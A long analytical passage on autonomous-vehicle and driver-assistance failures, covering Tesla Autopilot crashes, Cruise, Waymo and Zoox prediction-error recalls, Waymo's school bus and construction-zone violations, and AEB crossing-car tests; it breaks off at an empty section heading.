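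A similar crash in San Diego in July 2021 makes the account more plausible. A Tesla drove through a freeway closure at about 3 a.m. and hit an empty Highway Patrol car. Times of San Diego's *Woman Suspected of DUI Arrested After Crashing into CHP Vehicle on SR-56* (2021) relays a report that the driver said she had put the car on Autopilot and gone to sleep. NHTSA's original list includes a San Diego crash from that month, probably the same one. The agency confirmed that Autopilot or cruise control was on during the approach to every crash on the list.

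NHTSA excluded Full Self-Driving from its recall query, so the query as defined will not cover the Fairfield crash even if Tesla's data confirm the driver's account. The agency is separately investigating that system's performance in poor visibility. In crashes it reviewed for that investigation, the software did not detect that the cameras' view was impaired, or did not alert the driver, until immediately before impact. Nobody has established that impaired visibility contributed to the Fairfield crash.

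### Repeats when the number of encounters is unknown

The number of these crashes depends on how often cars using driver assistance approach a stopped emergency vehicle, how often the software fails to stop the car, and how often the driver then fails to step in. The 2021 update was meant to reduce the software's failures, and the 2023 recall was meant to reduce the drivers' failures. A crash count combines all three factors, so it cannot show which one changed.

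Of the 16 crashes on NHTSA's 2022 list, one happened in 2018, two in 2019, four in 2020, eight in 2021 and one in January 2022. Autopilot's crash risk per encounter could have fallen even as the count doubled each year through 2021, because the fleet was growing quickly and carmakers had to report such crashes from June 2021.

NHTSA counted fewer crashes per month after the recall, but this is weak evidence that the recall worked. It counted 68 frontal crashes in the year to August 2023, or between five and six a month. In the four and a half months after the recall, it found nine in remedied cars, or two a month. Tesla sent the update out in stages, so not every car had it for the whole period, and the second count was preliminary. The second count is also small enough that nine crashes could easily occur by chance if the expected number was anywhere from about 4 to 17.

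The crash counts are incomplete. NHTSA found that Tesla automatically receives data mainly from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, and airbags deploy in only 18% of crashes reported to police. Monthly totals also don't reliably show when crashes happened. Tesla reported 264 crashes involving driver assistance in September 2026, a record in Electrek's data, but that month's filings included the fatal Naples crash from May, according to UA.News.

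The nine frontal crashes show that the recall did not eliminate this type of crash, but they cannot show whether it became rarer. In May 2024 NHTSA asked Tesla for the weekly mileage driven on Autopilot with and without the remedy, which would allow a much fairer comparison. Testing the emergency-light update would require counting encounters with parked emergency vehicles, as it would for crossing trucks. The count would have to include vehicles the software never detected, which Tesla could perhaps find by searching for places where drivers suddenly braked or steered away.

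## A jointed bus and a pickup towed backwards: two robotaxi recalls

In most of the Tesla crashes described so far, the software missed the other vehicle or detected it late. Robotaxis have also hit vehicles they detected in good time. In March 2023 a Cruise car in San Francisco ran into the back of a jointed bus, and that December two Waymo cars in Phoenix hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. Both companies traced the crashes to software that wrongly predicted the other vehicle's motion. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported a similar error after a crash in Las Vegas in 2025.

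Nobody was injured in any of these crashes. They are useful because the companies owned every car involved, had the recordings, and published at least a short explanation of what went wrong.

### The bus in San Francisco

In San Francisco, an articulated bus, which has two sections joined by a flexible hinge, pulled out from a stop on Haight Street into the lane of a driverless car and came to a halt. The car was run by Cruise, then a unit of General Motors. Cruise's *Why We Do AV Software Recalls* reports that the car braked too late and hit the bus at about 10 mph.

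Cruise's recall filing, NHTSA's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), lists three conditions that had to occur together.

The car had to see both sections of the bus before its software recognised that the bus could bend. The software then predicted that the rear section would follow the path of the front one. This is a sensible way to predict a turn, because the hinge pulls the rear section around after the front. If the car had only ever seen the rear section, it would presumably have treated it as an ordinary vehicle and judged its motion by the speed of that section alone.

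Next, the rear section had to hide the front section completely. From then on the sensors could not measure the front section, so the software relied on a prediction of where it was going. Driving software has to make such predictions, or it would lose track of a pedestrian who walked behind a parked van. But the prediction gets less reliable the longer the object stays hidden.

Finally, the bus had to slow down close to the car within a few seconds of the front section disappearing from view. The software still treated the front as moving forward, so it predicted that the rear would keep moving too. The filing doesn't explain the time limit, but it may reflect how long the software kept using its last prediction for a hidden section.

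The rear section of the bus was visible and slowing down the whole time. On a straight road, the hinge keeps both sections moving at the same speed, so the software could have used the rear's measured speed to correct its estimate of the front. Instead, its estimate for the hidden front section overrode its measurement of the rear.

A short delay in braking is enough to cause a crash like this. Suppose a bus brakes gently, at 1.5 metres per second squared, and the car behind holds its speed for three seconds. The gap shrinks by ½ × 1.5 × 3², or 6.75 metres, and the car is then moving 4.5 metres per second (10 mph) faster than the bus. Cruise did not publish the actual gap or delay.

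A simpler system that did not model hinged vehicles might have braked in time. Cruise's own earlier software may also have handled this situation better, because the company told NHTSA that it had introduced the faulty part in a release on 12 January 2023, ten weeks before the crash. Cruise pointed out that its cars had driven more than a million driverless miles without another collision of this type, but only the miles since that release tested the faulty software, and the company did not say how many there were.

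### The pickup in Phoenix

On the morning of 11 December 2023, a tow truck was driving straight along a centre turn lane in Phoenix, towing a pickup backwards. The pickup hung at an angle, so part of it stuck out into the lane to the right. A driverless Waymo car came up from behind in that lane and hit the pickup. The tow truck kept going, and a second Waymo car hit the same pickup.

Waymo reported to NHTSA that the first car was travelling at 35 mph at 10:25 (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-7013*, 2024) and the second at 23 mph at 10:27 (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-6878*, 2023). All the vehicles were moving in the same direction, so the impacts were much gentler than those speeds suggest.

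Waymo's *Voluntary recall of our previous software* (2024) gives the cause as a "persistent orientation mismatch" between the pickup and the tow truck. The recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), adds that the towed vehicle's rearmost axle had a significant steer angle. On a pickup towed backwards, the rearmost axle is the steering axle. Its wheels were apparently rolling along the road while turned to one side.

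Rolling wheels resist moving sideways, so on a straight road they line up with the direction of travel. If the wheels are turned 20 degrees relative to the body, the body stays 20 degrees out of line with the road. With 4.6 metres between the tow hook and the pickup's front bumper, the bumper would trail about 1.6 metres to one side. Waymo has not published the real angle, so these figures are only an illustration.

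### How a vehicle's orientation misleads a motion model

In a simple motion model, the part of the software that forecasts an object's path, a vehicle travels in the direction it faces. If its speed is v and it faces at an angle θ to the road, the forecast has it moving along the road at v cos θ and across it at v sin θ. This usually works well because a car's wheels keep it from sliding sideways. Orientation is also useful early on, because software can estimate it from a single moment's data, while measuring a change of position takes longer.

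The pickup broke this rule in two ways: it was moving backwards, and it was not moving along the line of its own body. Software can handle the first by treating the pickup as a reversing vehicle, but a reversing vehicle still moves along that line. At 30 mph (13.4 metres per second) and 20 degrees, the model would calculate that the pickup was moving left at 4.6 metres per second and predict that it would be out of the Waymo car's lane in less than half a second. The pickup's actual sideways speed was about zero.

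Recognising that the pickup was being towed would not necessarily have helped. An ordinary trailer swings into line behind the vehicle pulling it. If φ is the angle between them, v is the towing vehicle's speed and L is the distance from the hitch to the trailer's axle, the angle changes at a rate of −(v/L) sin φ. With L at 3.7 metres and the same speed as before, an angle of 20 degrees shrinks to about half a degree in one second. A model that treated the pickup as an ordinary trailer would also have predicted that it would leave the lane, this time by straightening out behind the tow truck.

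The trailer explanation fits slightly better, because according to the filing the pickup was "persistently not tracking behind the towing vehicle". Either error would make the lane ahead appear clear. But Waymo has not said what path its software predicted, so both explanations are inferences. The software may not have contained either equation. A neural network trained on ordinary traffic could learn to make the same errors, because nearly every vehicle there moves in the direction it faces and nearly every trailer straightens out.

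The pickup's recent track would have been enough to predict its path correctly, since it had been holding its angle and its place on the road. An editor argued in The Autopian's *Two Self-Driving Waymo Taxis Get Confused By A Pickup Being Towed Backwards* that no human driver would have been confused, because everyone has seen towed cars and knows how they move. That seems right, at least for a driver who had watched the pickup for a few seconds.

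Waymo told NHTSA that its cars were exceptionally unlikely to meet vehicles towed this way. That may be true, but the software seems to have been quite likely to fail when they did. Both known encounters ended in a collision, although other Waymo cars could have passed the pickup safely without anyone reporting it. Cruise's cars, by contrast, met jointed buses every day, and the software failed only with a particular combination of positions and timing.

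### Zoox and a car that stopped

On 8 April 2025 an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi in Las Vegas hit a passenger car that had come from the side. The robotaxi had predicted that the car would keep going, so it slowed and steered right, according to a company statement quoted in *Zoox issues software recall following Las Vegas incident* (James, 2025). The car instead stopped in the shoulder lane to let the robotaxi pass, and the robotaxi braked hard but did not stop in time.

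Steering right would have made sense if the car had kept crossing the road and cleared the space behind it. Once the car stopped, steering right took the robotaxi towards it. Unlike the Teslas at Williston and Delray Beach, the robotaxi reacted to a crossing vehicle, but its software relied too heavily on that vehicle continuing to cross.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-029* (2025) describes the fault as an "inaccurately confident prediction" at speeds above 40 mph. Confidence affects which manoeuvre the planning software chooses. As an invented example, suppose steering right has a harm score of 0 if the other car keeps going and 100 if it stops, while braking early in the lane has a score of 5 either way. Steering is then better only if the chance of the car continuing is above 95%. If the true chance is 80%, steering has an average harm score of 20, four times that of braking,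 but software that estimated the chance at 99% would still steer.

Zoox's two descriptions do not quite match. The filing describes vehicles that creep forward from a driveway and then halt, but in the company's statement the passenger car was "quickly approaching" the robotaxi's lane. Predicting that the car would pull out was a worse mistake if it was creeping, because drivers who creep out of a driveway are often waiting for a gap, and software should expect many of them to stop. Software has better reason to expect a fast-approaching car to pull out.

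### Comparing the fixes

All three companies updated their cars before they filed a recall, so each filing concerned software that was no longer on the road.

| | Cruise | Waymo | Zoox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 23 March 2023 | 11 December 2023 | 8 April 2025 |
| Vehicles in the recall | 300 | 444 | 270 |
| From crash to first release of the update | 2 days | 9 days | 8 days |
| From crash to update of the whole fleet | 2 days | 32 days | 9 days |
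| From crash to recall filing | 11 days | 67 days | 23 days |

Cruise may have been faster partly because it had an easier problem to fix. The fault was only ten weeks old, so engineers could look at what had changed in January. The version numbers in the filing also suggest that the remedy was a patch to a release from February. Waymo had to deal with a towing arrangement that its software may never have handled correctly.

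Waymo also took more than three weeks to update its fleet. A gradual release can reveal new errors before they reach every car, but it left some cars driving with the old software for a month after the crashes. The Autopian suggested that a company might consider stopping its service when two cars crash in the same way minutes apart. Zoox stopped all its driverless cars after a single crash. Two days later, it restarted them in areas where the speed limit kept them below 40 mph, because its simulations showed the fault only above that speed.

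The companies disclosed little about their testing. Cruise wrote that its tests indicated "this specific issue would not recur", and that simulations showed similar crashes were extremely unlikely even under very similar conditions. It did not report the number of simulations or a failure rate. Waymo wrote that it had rigorously tested and validated its fix, but did not say how. Zoox told NHTSA that it had tested its update in simulation and on test vehicles with drivers, then put it through a safety clearance process.

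None of the three companies said whether it had retrained a model, rewritten a rule or done both. The Autopian joked that Waymo had put the strange situation in its "training files", but Waymo did not mention training in its post or its filing, and it left the filing's field for the cause unanswered. The companies also did not say whether the updates had side effects. For example, software that brakes sooner behind buses might also brake more often for no reason.

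The speed of the fixes doesn't show whether the companies retrained their models. Two days is very little time to collect and label recordings of a rare event, retrain a model on them and check the result. But Cruise's cars drove near jointed buses every day, so the company probably already had plenty of recordings, and it could have simulated variations of the crash. Engineers could instead have written a rule that gave priority to the measured speed of the visible section. These cases are good evidence that a company can change its software quickly after a prediction failure, but they provide almost no evidence about retraining.

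### Later collisions and what their absence would prove

No public record appears to exist of another Cruise car hitting a jointed vehicle in this way. Cruise's next serious crashes were of other types, including a collision with a fire truck that August, reported in *San Francisco orders Cruise to cut robotaxi fleet by half* (Hull, 2023). In November, Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, according to *Vogt resigns as CEO of Cruise following safety concerns over self-driving vehicles* (Michigan Public, 2023). The company had suspended driverless operations by then, so the bus fix had been in driverless service for only about seven months.

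Waymo has reported later collisions with towed vehicles, but the clearest examples are not repeats. In San Francisco in 2024, a pickup changed lanes and its trailer hit a Waymo car that had already stopped (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-9167*, 2024). In Phoenix the following summer, a turning trailer hit a stationary Waymo car (Platform Aeronaut, *NHTSA SGO crash report 30270-11565*, 2025). Better prediction of the trailer's path might have led the Phoenix car to wait further back, but the report does not show that a wrong prediction contributed.

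EVWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi Crash Tests Public Trust in Autonomous EVs* (2026) describes a "recent" collision in Phoenix between a Waymo car and a pickup on tow. No matching crash report has turned up, and the account may be a retelling of the 2023 case.

If Waymo's cars have not repeated the crash, that is some evidence that the software fix worked. Waymo had driven just over 10 million driverless miles by February 2024, with one known encounter of this type. It passed 100 million miles in July 2025, according to NHTSA. At that rate of encounters, the extra 90 million miles would have included about nine more. If the old software would have crashed every time, the chance of seeing no crashes over those miles would be about 1 in 8,000.

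That evidence is weaker than it looks because it depends on a rate estimated from a single event. At the usual 95% confidence level, one event in 10 million miles is compatible with a true rate as low as one in about 400 million. At that rate, Waymo would have had an 80% chance of driving the extra 90 million miles without meeting another such pickup, whether or not the fix worked. Koopman (2023) argued that a company needs more than 100 million miles to prove that its cars save lives. Mileage is even weaker evidence about how the cars handle one unusual towing arrangement, because they drive nearly all of those miles without encountering it.

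A repeat might also go unreported. NHTSA has since changed its crash-reporting order, which now sets a minimum amount of property damage for less severe crashes of automated vehicles, according to a 2026 notice from the agency. A low-speed bump like those in Phoenix could fall below that minimum. Even if there were no more crashes, that would not show which change had prevented them, because Waymo has released other software since.

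NHTSA has not published a test of the fix either. In May 2024 it opened an investigation into 22 incidents involving Waymo's cars, such as collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles, but did not include the two pickup reports. It closed the investigation in July 2025, citing recalls over a utility pole and roadway barriers, according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

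Whether these failures have recurred also depends on how broadly one defines them. Cruise's filing describes such a specific sequence that an exact repeat was always unlikely. But Cruise had already recalled its software in 2022, after a crash that injured two people, because it could wrongly predict an oncoming vehicle's path (Claims Journal, 2023). In 2016, when Waymo was still Google's self-driving car project, one of its cars pulled out in front of a bus because the software predicted that the bus would yield. Google then made the software less likely to predict that buses and other large vehicles would yield (Claims Journal, 2016). Each update addressed a particular wrong assumption, and the next prediction failure involved a different one.

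Companies can learn more by counting mistakes that do not end in a crash. Zoox did this in 2025, when its robotaxis were crossing lane lines unnecessarily near intersections. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E090* (2025) records 62 instances between late August and early December, none of which led to a collision, so counting only collisions would not have revealed the problem. Zoox released an update on 7 November, found through continued monitoring that the update had fixed only some of the causes, and released another on 19 December.

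## Stopped school buses, 2025 and 2026: violations after Waymo's software fix

Zoox counted its cars' lane-crossing errors from its own recordings, but outsiders can also count how often robotaxis pass stopped school buses, because many buses carry cameras to catch drivers who don't stop. Every US state requires drivers to stop for a school bus that has its red lights flashing and its stop arm (a hinged stop sign) extended. In autumn 2025, school bus cameras in Austin, Texas, recorded Waymo cars illegally passing stopped buses 19 times. Waymo finished updating the software across its fleet on 17 November. Two weeks later the cameras recorded another violation, and more followed.

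The school bus case is the best-documented test of whether a fleet-wide fix ends a known failure. Waymo owned every car and gave exact dates for its update, and a school district counted the violations independently. School bus encounters are also common. Waymo's safety chief, Mauricio Peña, said the company's cars safely handle thousands of them a week (Blad, 2026, *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*). By contrast, the towed-pickup recall followed a single known encounter in about 10 million miles.

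### Why the cars set off again

Waymo filed recall 25E-084, which covers 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December 2025. The filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), describes cars that had stopped or were stopping for a school bus and then drove on while the bus's lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out.

The cause was a conflict between two driving rules. Waymo had designed its software not to hold up "priority vehicles", which include public and school buses. If a car yielding to a school bus calculated that it might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle, it could drive on to get out of the way. That makes sense when a bus is trying to pull out, but the law requires the car to stay stopped while children are getting on or off.

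The rule about priority vehicles existed before the problem did. Waymo told NHTSA that the cars began behaving this way only with a software release dated 20 August 2025, which it deployed broadly in mid-September. That release changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions, so the software sometimes calculated that the car was in the way. The change exposed a weakness in a different part of the software, one that engineers could easily miss if they tested each part separately. Cruise's bus crash also followed a new release.

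This was a response failure, because the car detected the bus and started to yield but then applied the wrong rule. A faulty prediction seems to have triggered the error, but it should not have mattered, because a car has to wait for a loading school bus whatever the bus is about to do. Waymo corrected the rule so that the car now prioritizes staying still for the bus over getting out of its way. Waymo wrote that the update also contained other improvements around school buses but did not describe them, and it did not mention retraining.

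### Violations that the recall does not explain

The case that drew NHTSA's attention happened in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. A Waymo car approached the right side of a stopped school bus from a side street. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and down its left side, passing near children who were getting off and then passing the extended stop arm. NHTSA opened investigation PE25-013 on 17 October.

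According to NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show*, Waymo said that the bus was blocking a driveway the car was leaving, that the lights and stop sign were not visible, and that the car kept a safe distance from the children. The stop arm was on the far side of the bus, so the car may well not have seen it at first, but the car then drove along that whole side. If the car never registered the signals, this was a detection failure, which is different from the defect in the recall.

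The publicity led the Austin Independent School District to check its own recordings. Its assistant police chief, Travis Pickford, said no bus driver had told the district about Waymo cars passing buses, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*. The district eventually found 19 violations between 19 August, the first day of school, and 14 November.

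The recalled defect explains at most 12 of these violations, the number of citations Waymo linked to it. The earliest of those was from 25 September, but the Austin cameras had recorded violations since the first week of school, about a month before the August release reached most of the fleet. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Waymo cars ignored stopped school buses in Atlanta. What happens now?* (2025) reported six cases in Atlanta since May, so at least one probably happened before the release.

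The Austin videos also show different kinds of mistake. In some, the car stops briefly and then drives around the bus, as the recall describes. In others, NewsNation reported, the car drives past the first of the bus's two stop arms, stops abruptly alongside, and then passes the second. A car that brakes only once it is beside the bus has probably recognised the bus or its signals too late, and correcting the priority rule would not help with that.

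### The update and the violations after it

Waymo's engineers found the defect in October, while analysing a rise in the number of cars passing school buses. On 30 October an internal safety committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and Waymo sent it to the fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November.

On the first day of that rollout, Waymo told the district in a letter that it had updated its software to improve performance around school buses. Five of the 19 violations came after that letter. In one, the car stopped while a student crossed in front of it, then drove on while the student was still in the road. Austin ISD's lawyers replied in *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025) that the updates were "clearly not working as intended". That conclusion was premature, because all five violations happened during the rollout, and nobody outside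 Waymo could tell whether those cars had the new software.

The district also demanded that Waymo stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee that its cars would obey the law. Waymo refused (CBS News, *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*, 2025). In a statement to KSAT, Peña argued that the update had made the cars better than human drivers at handling stopped school buses, but he gave no figures (*Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025).

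Waymo had not yet filed a recall. On 24 November, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked the company on NHTSA's behalf whether it had a fix and, if so, whether it would file a recall.

The next violation, on 1 December, is much better evidence about the fix, because every car had been running the new software for two weeks by then. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, said in FOX Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars* that the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the car passed. That rules out the most forgivable case, in which the lights come on just as a car reaches the bus.

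Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the next day. Three more violations followed in December and another on 12 January, bringing the total to 24, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. The Independent's *Waymo cars breaking law in Austin despite software update, new video shows* describes the video from 19 December, in which the car appears to slow without fully stopping as an adult and a child cross in front of it. In Atlanta the count rose from six in early December to nine by late January, but the dates of the last three are not public.

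### Collecting data on the district's buses

Waymo and the district also collected data together. School Transportation News' *Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses* describes a four-hour test with two Waymo cars and seven school buses. A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that the company had gathered data on "various light patterns and conditions" and was reviewing what it had learned.

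The recall defect affected cars that were already yielding to the bus, so it had little to do with light patterns. But Waymo's interest in those patterns suggests it thought its cars sometimes failed to recognise active signals. Flashing lights are harder to read than steady ones because they are dark for part of each cycle, so software has to combine several images to determine whether they are on.

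Waymo's cars passed more stopped buses after the test, but Waymo was still reviewing the recordings in January, so this does not show that they were useless. No public record links a later software release to the test. The test also used only seven of the district's 519 buses and lasted four hours, so it could cover only a limited range of weather, traffic and daylight. It is the clearest public example in these cases of a company deliberately collecting data on a specific failure, but its effect is unknown.

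### A remote worker's wrong answer

The violation on 12 January had a different cause. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is mainly about that violation.

At about 7:55 a.m., in clear daylight, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two lanes in each direction, a turning lane and no median, so traffic both ways had to stop. An empty oncoming Waymo car stopped first. Three cars then passed the bus from behind.

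The Waymo car sent a question to the company's remote assistance staff: "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, another car passed the bus in the lane beside it. An agent in Novi, Michigan, then answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed.

The software detected the bus and stopped correctly. The car then drove on because a human agent gave the wrong answer to its query about the bus's signals. As far as the public record shows, this was not the defect covered by the recall. The NTSB has not explained why the agent made the mistake or what the agent could see. Four drivers had already passed the bus by then, which may have made the signals seem inactive.

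Waymo could reduce the risk of such mistakes by making the car wait until its own cameras showed that the lights were off, whatever the agent answered. But a car that misread the lights could then block the road for a long time, which is presumably why Waymo lets a person decide. Nearly six weeks before the incident, NHTSA had told Waymo in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) to describe the role of remote assistance and the criteria for letting a car proceed past a stopped school bus.

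The NTSB opened investigation HWY26FH007 on 23 January. It also covers a violation on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and one on 25 March, reported in Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle*. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. The causes of most violations after the fix will remain unclear until the report appears.

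### What "a majority" after the fix means

On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26-006, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents. NHTSA wrote that "a majority of incidents" came after the remedy date, according to Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March 2026", according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*.

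The Austin violations on the public record show that both statements can be true. The number of school weeks in the table is an estimate that assumes a week off at Thanksgiving, two weeks in winter, one in spring, and a summer break from late May to mid-August.

| Period | School weeks | Known Austin violations | Per school week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 19 August to 14 November 2025 | 13 | 19 | 1.5 |
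| 17 November 2025 to 14 January 2026 | 5.5 | 6 | 1.1 |
| 15 January to 31 March 2026 | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1 April to 6 November 2026 | 20 | 0 citations, according to Waymo | 0 |

The rate barely fell in the first two months after the November update, and a drop that small could easily be chance. It fell more after mid-January. If the record is reasonably complete, the November update did not solve the problem, but something later may have.

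According to NHTSA, a majority of the violations came after the fix, so the fix did not end them, but it may still have reduced their rate. There were about 13 school weeks before the fix and 35 after it. If the weekly rate had stayed constant, 73% of the violations would have come after the fix. If the fix had halved the rate, 57% still would have. A growing fleet would raise both figures.

The public counts also don't match NHTSA's statement. Austin and Atlanta recorded 25 violations before the fix, and only about ten cases are known after it. Either NHTSA knows of many later incidents that are not public, or it did not count all of the earlier ones. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) notes that NHTSA lists eight citations from Austin in its summary and keeps the total confidential. A recall query is only an investigation, and NHTSA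 has not found that the remedy failed.

### What a count of citations leaves out

Waymo's citation-free period is fairly strong evidence of improvement. At the autumn 2025 rate, the company would have received about 30 citations in Austin alone between April and early November. This comparison assumes the district's cameras were working and its staff reviewed the recordings as before. Waymo's statement covers 31 weeks, but schools were closed for about 11 of them.

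But the absence of citations doesn't prove there were no violations. Waymo traced the recall defect back to an event on 22 September 2025 that its own monitoring had found and for which no citation was issued. Austin has cameras on all its school buses, but a district without them would depend on witnesses, and Austin's bus drivers had reported nothing. Another city may therefore have few reports only because nobody there is checking.

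As with parked emergency vehicles, the count means little without the number of encounters. Suppose Waymo's Austin cars met 300 stopped buses a week in the autumn and 600 a week in the winter, because the fleet had grown. A fall from 1.5 to 1.1 violations a week would then be a fall from one in 200 encounters to one in about 550, and the weekly count would greatly understate the improvement. Violations could also fall without any improvement in the software if Waymo routed its cars away from bus stops.

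Peña's comparison with human drivers also leaves out how often Waymo's cars met a stopped bus. By the time the district had recorded 19 Waymo violations, it had mailed more than 6,700 citations since August, according to NewsNation, so Waymo accounted for about one in 350. Its cars did better than the average driver only if they made up more than one in 350 of the vehicles that met a stopped bus. Five of the six vehicles that passed the bus on East Oltorf Street had human drivers, but one morning is too small a sample for a comparison.

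FOX 7 Austin reported that 98% of the drivers the district cites do not repeat the violation. Comparing that rate with Waymo's 24 violations is unfair to Waymo, because a whole fleet meets far more stopped buses than one driver does. But the public could reasonably expect a robotaxi company to correct its whole fleet after a violation, since a software update, unlike a citation to one driver, reaches every car.

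Waymo could work out the rate from its recordings. In December 2025 NHTSA asked how many times each vehicle had encountered a stopped school bus, but no answer is public.

### Construction zones: a failure that came back twice

Waymo had a similar problem on freeways in 2026, but in that case it restricted its service. On 11 and 19 April, six of its cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo limited freeway driving until it had introduced measures to help the cars better recognise and respond to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes with active construction.

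Waymo restricted freeway driving again and decided on a recall. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes the May events to cars giving too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failing to recognise the construction zone, or both. The first is a response failure much like the one with school buses, in which a sensible rule overrode a more important one, and the second is a detection failure. The remedy was meant to address both, and to slow cars when they detected that they might be in a construction zone. Waymo began updating the cars on 16 June, resumed freeway driving on 25 June and finished the update on 29 June.

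Cars then entered closed lanes eight times between 1 October and 6 November, and three more did so on 9 November, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026). California barred Waymo's driverless cars from its freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into active construction zones. The Straits Times reported in *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* that the company stopped freeway trips nationwide and filed another recall on 19 November, but was still working on a remedy. Waymo said there had been no collisions or injuries.

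Taking cars off the freeway prevents this failure while the restriction lasts, but doesn't show whether the software has improved. The April measures may not have applied to the May events, because recognising a planned ramp closure is different from recognising a row of cones beside an open lane. The June update addressed construction zones more generally, but cars still entered closed lanes in the autumn. The November recall includes only incidents from 1 October onward, more than three months after freeway driving resumed. If there were none in between, the June fix would have looked successful in September. Seven months without a school bus citation could be similarly misleading.

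## How current systems handle crossing vehicles: track tests, level crossings and crash rates

Counts of crashes and citations are hard to interpret when nobody outside the company knows how often its cars encountered the hazard. Track tests avoid that problem because the testers decide how many times a vehicle crosses and how fast. In a 2022 track test, four popular cars with automatic emergency braking (AEB) hit every crossing car without sounding a warning. European safety ratings now include crossing cars, but the US federal AEB rule does not.

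On public roads, Tesla drivers have filmed Full Self-Driving (FSD) going through lowered barriers at level crossings, where the crossing vehicle is a train. Waymo's robotaxis, however, have had far fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers.

### AAA's intersection tests

AAA, the American motoring association, tested automatic emergency braking on 2022 models of the Honda CR-V, Toyota RAV4, Ford Explorer and Chevrolet Equinox, according to The Drive's *Automatic Emergency Braking Isn’t As Safe as You Might Think*. In one intersection test, another car crossed at a right angle, and in the other, the test car turned left in front of an oncoming car. AAA (2022) chose these two crash types because they accounted for 39.2% of deaths in crashes between two passenger vehicles from 2016 to 2020. This figure excludes crashes in which the striking vehicle had lost traction or left the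 road.

The table combines AAA's figures with results reported by MotorBiscuit.

| Target | Test car's speed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Stationary car ahead | 30 mph | Avoided in 17 of 20 runs |
| Stationary car ahead | 40 mph | Two models hit it in all five runs, the other two at least once |
| Car crossing at a right angle | 30 mph | Never avoided, no warning or braking |
| Oncoming car, during a left turn | 10 mph | Never avoided, no warning or braking |

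The complete lack of warnings suggests that the carmakers had not designed these systems to react to crossing cars. Six years earlier, NHTSA had investigated the Williston crash and found that this was true across the industry.

The radar filter that can hide a slow-moving trailer probably does not explain the result. If two cars on a collision course approach an intersection at right angles, both at 30 mph, each stays 45 degrees to the side of the other's direction of travel until they meet. Each car closes on a stationary object at that angle at 21 mph and on the other car at 42 mph, so a radar could easily tell them apart if it covered such a wide angle.

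The car also has to detect the danger early. Stopping from 30 mph takes about 18 metres, assuming the same half-second delay and 0.8 g of braking as before. When the car is that far from the collision point, the crossing car is also 18 metres from it, so the software has to predict that the paths will meet while the lane ahead is still empty.

Wider sensor coverage would help less with the highway crashes. At the speeds of the Delray Beach crash, the part of the trailer that the car hit was about 9 degrees to the side throughout the approach, well within a forward camera's view.

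### Euro NCAP's crossing scenario

Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, runs a test called a straight crossing path. WISE Lab's *EURO NCAP Crash Avoidance Scenarios*, a set of simulations based on the tests, defines this as a car driving straight across a junction towards a vehicle on a perpendicular path. The two are timed so that the front of the test car will hit the side of the other vehicle unless something changes. In one version, the other vehicle comes from the far side of the road, and an obstruction can be added to hide it at first.

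The scenario is also part of Euro NCAP's 2026 tests, which MathWorks has reproduced in its simulation software. ETSC's *Euro NCAP* (2026) describes these tests as part of the programme's biggest overhaul in more than a decade. Crash avoidance is now one of four parts of the rating. The rating is voluntary, but it gives carmakers a reason to add braking for crossing cars, which AAA's four test cars lacked.

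A buyer could still learn little from a good score about how a car handles semitrailers, because the test target is a soft dummy shaped like a passenger car. It has no gap underneath and is short enough to fit easily in a camera's view. A detector could learn to recognise that shape from the side and still miss a plain 16-metre trailer.

Euro NCAP itself has worried about carmakers tuning cars to its tests. Michiel van Ratingen, its secretary general, told CarExpert that the programme had mostly tested fixed combinations of speed and scenario, and that "we need to step away from those single point optimisations." The current protocol, which Euro NCAP (2026) published in July, pairs predictions of a car's performance with verification tests. Checking a larger range of conditions makes it harder for carmakers to pass by preparing for a few known runs, but it does not cover vehicle shapes outside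 that range.

### Trailers and motorcycles in US tests

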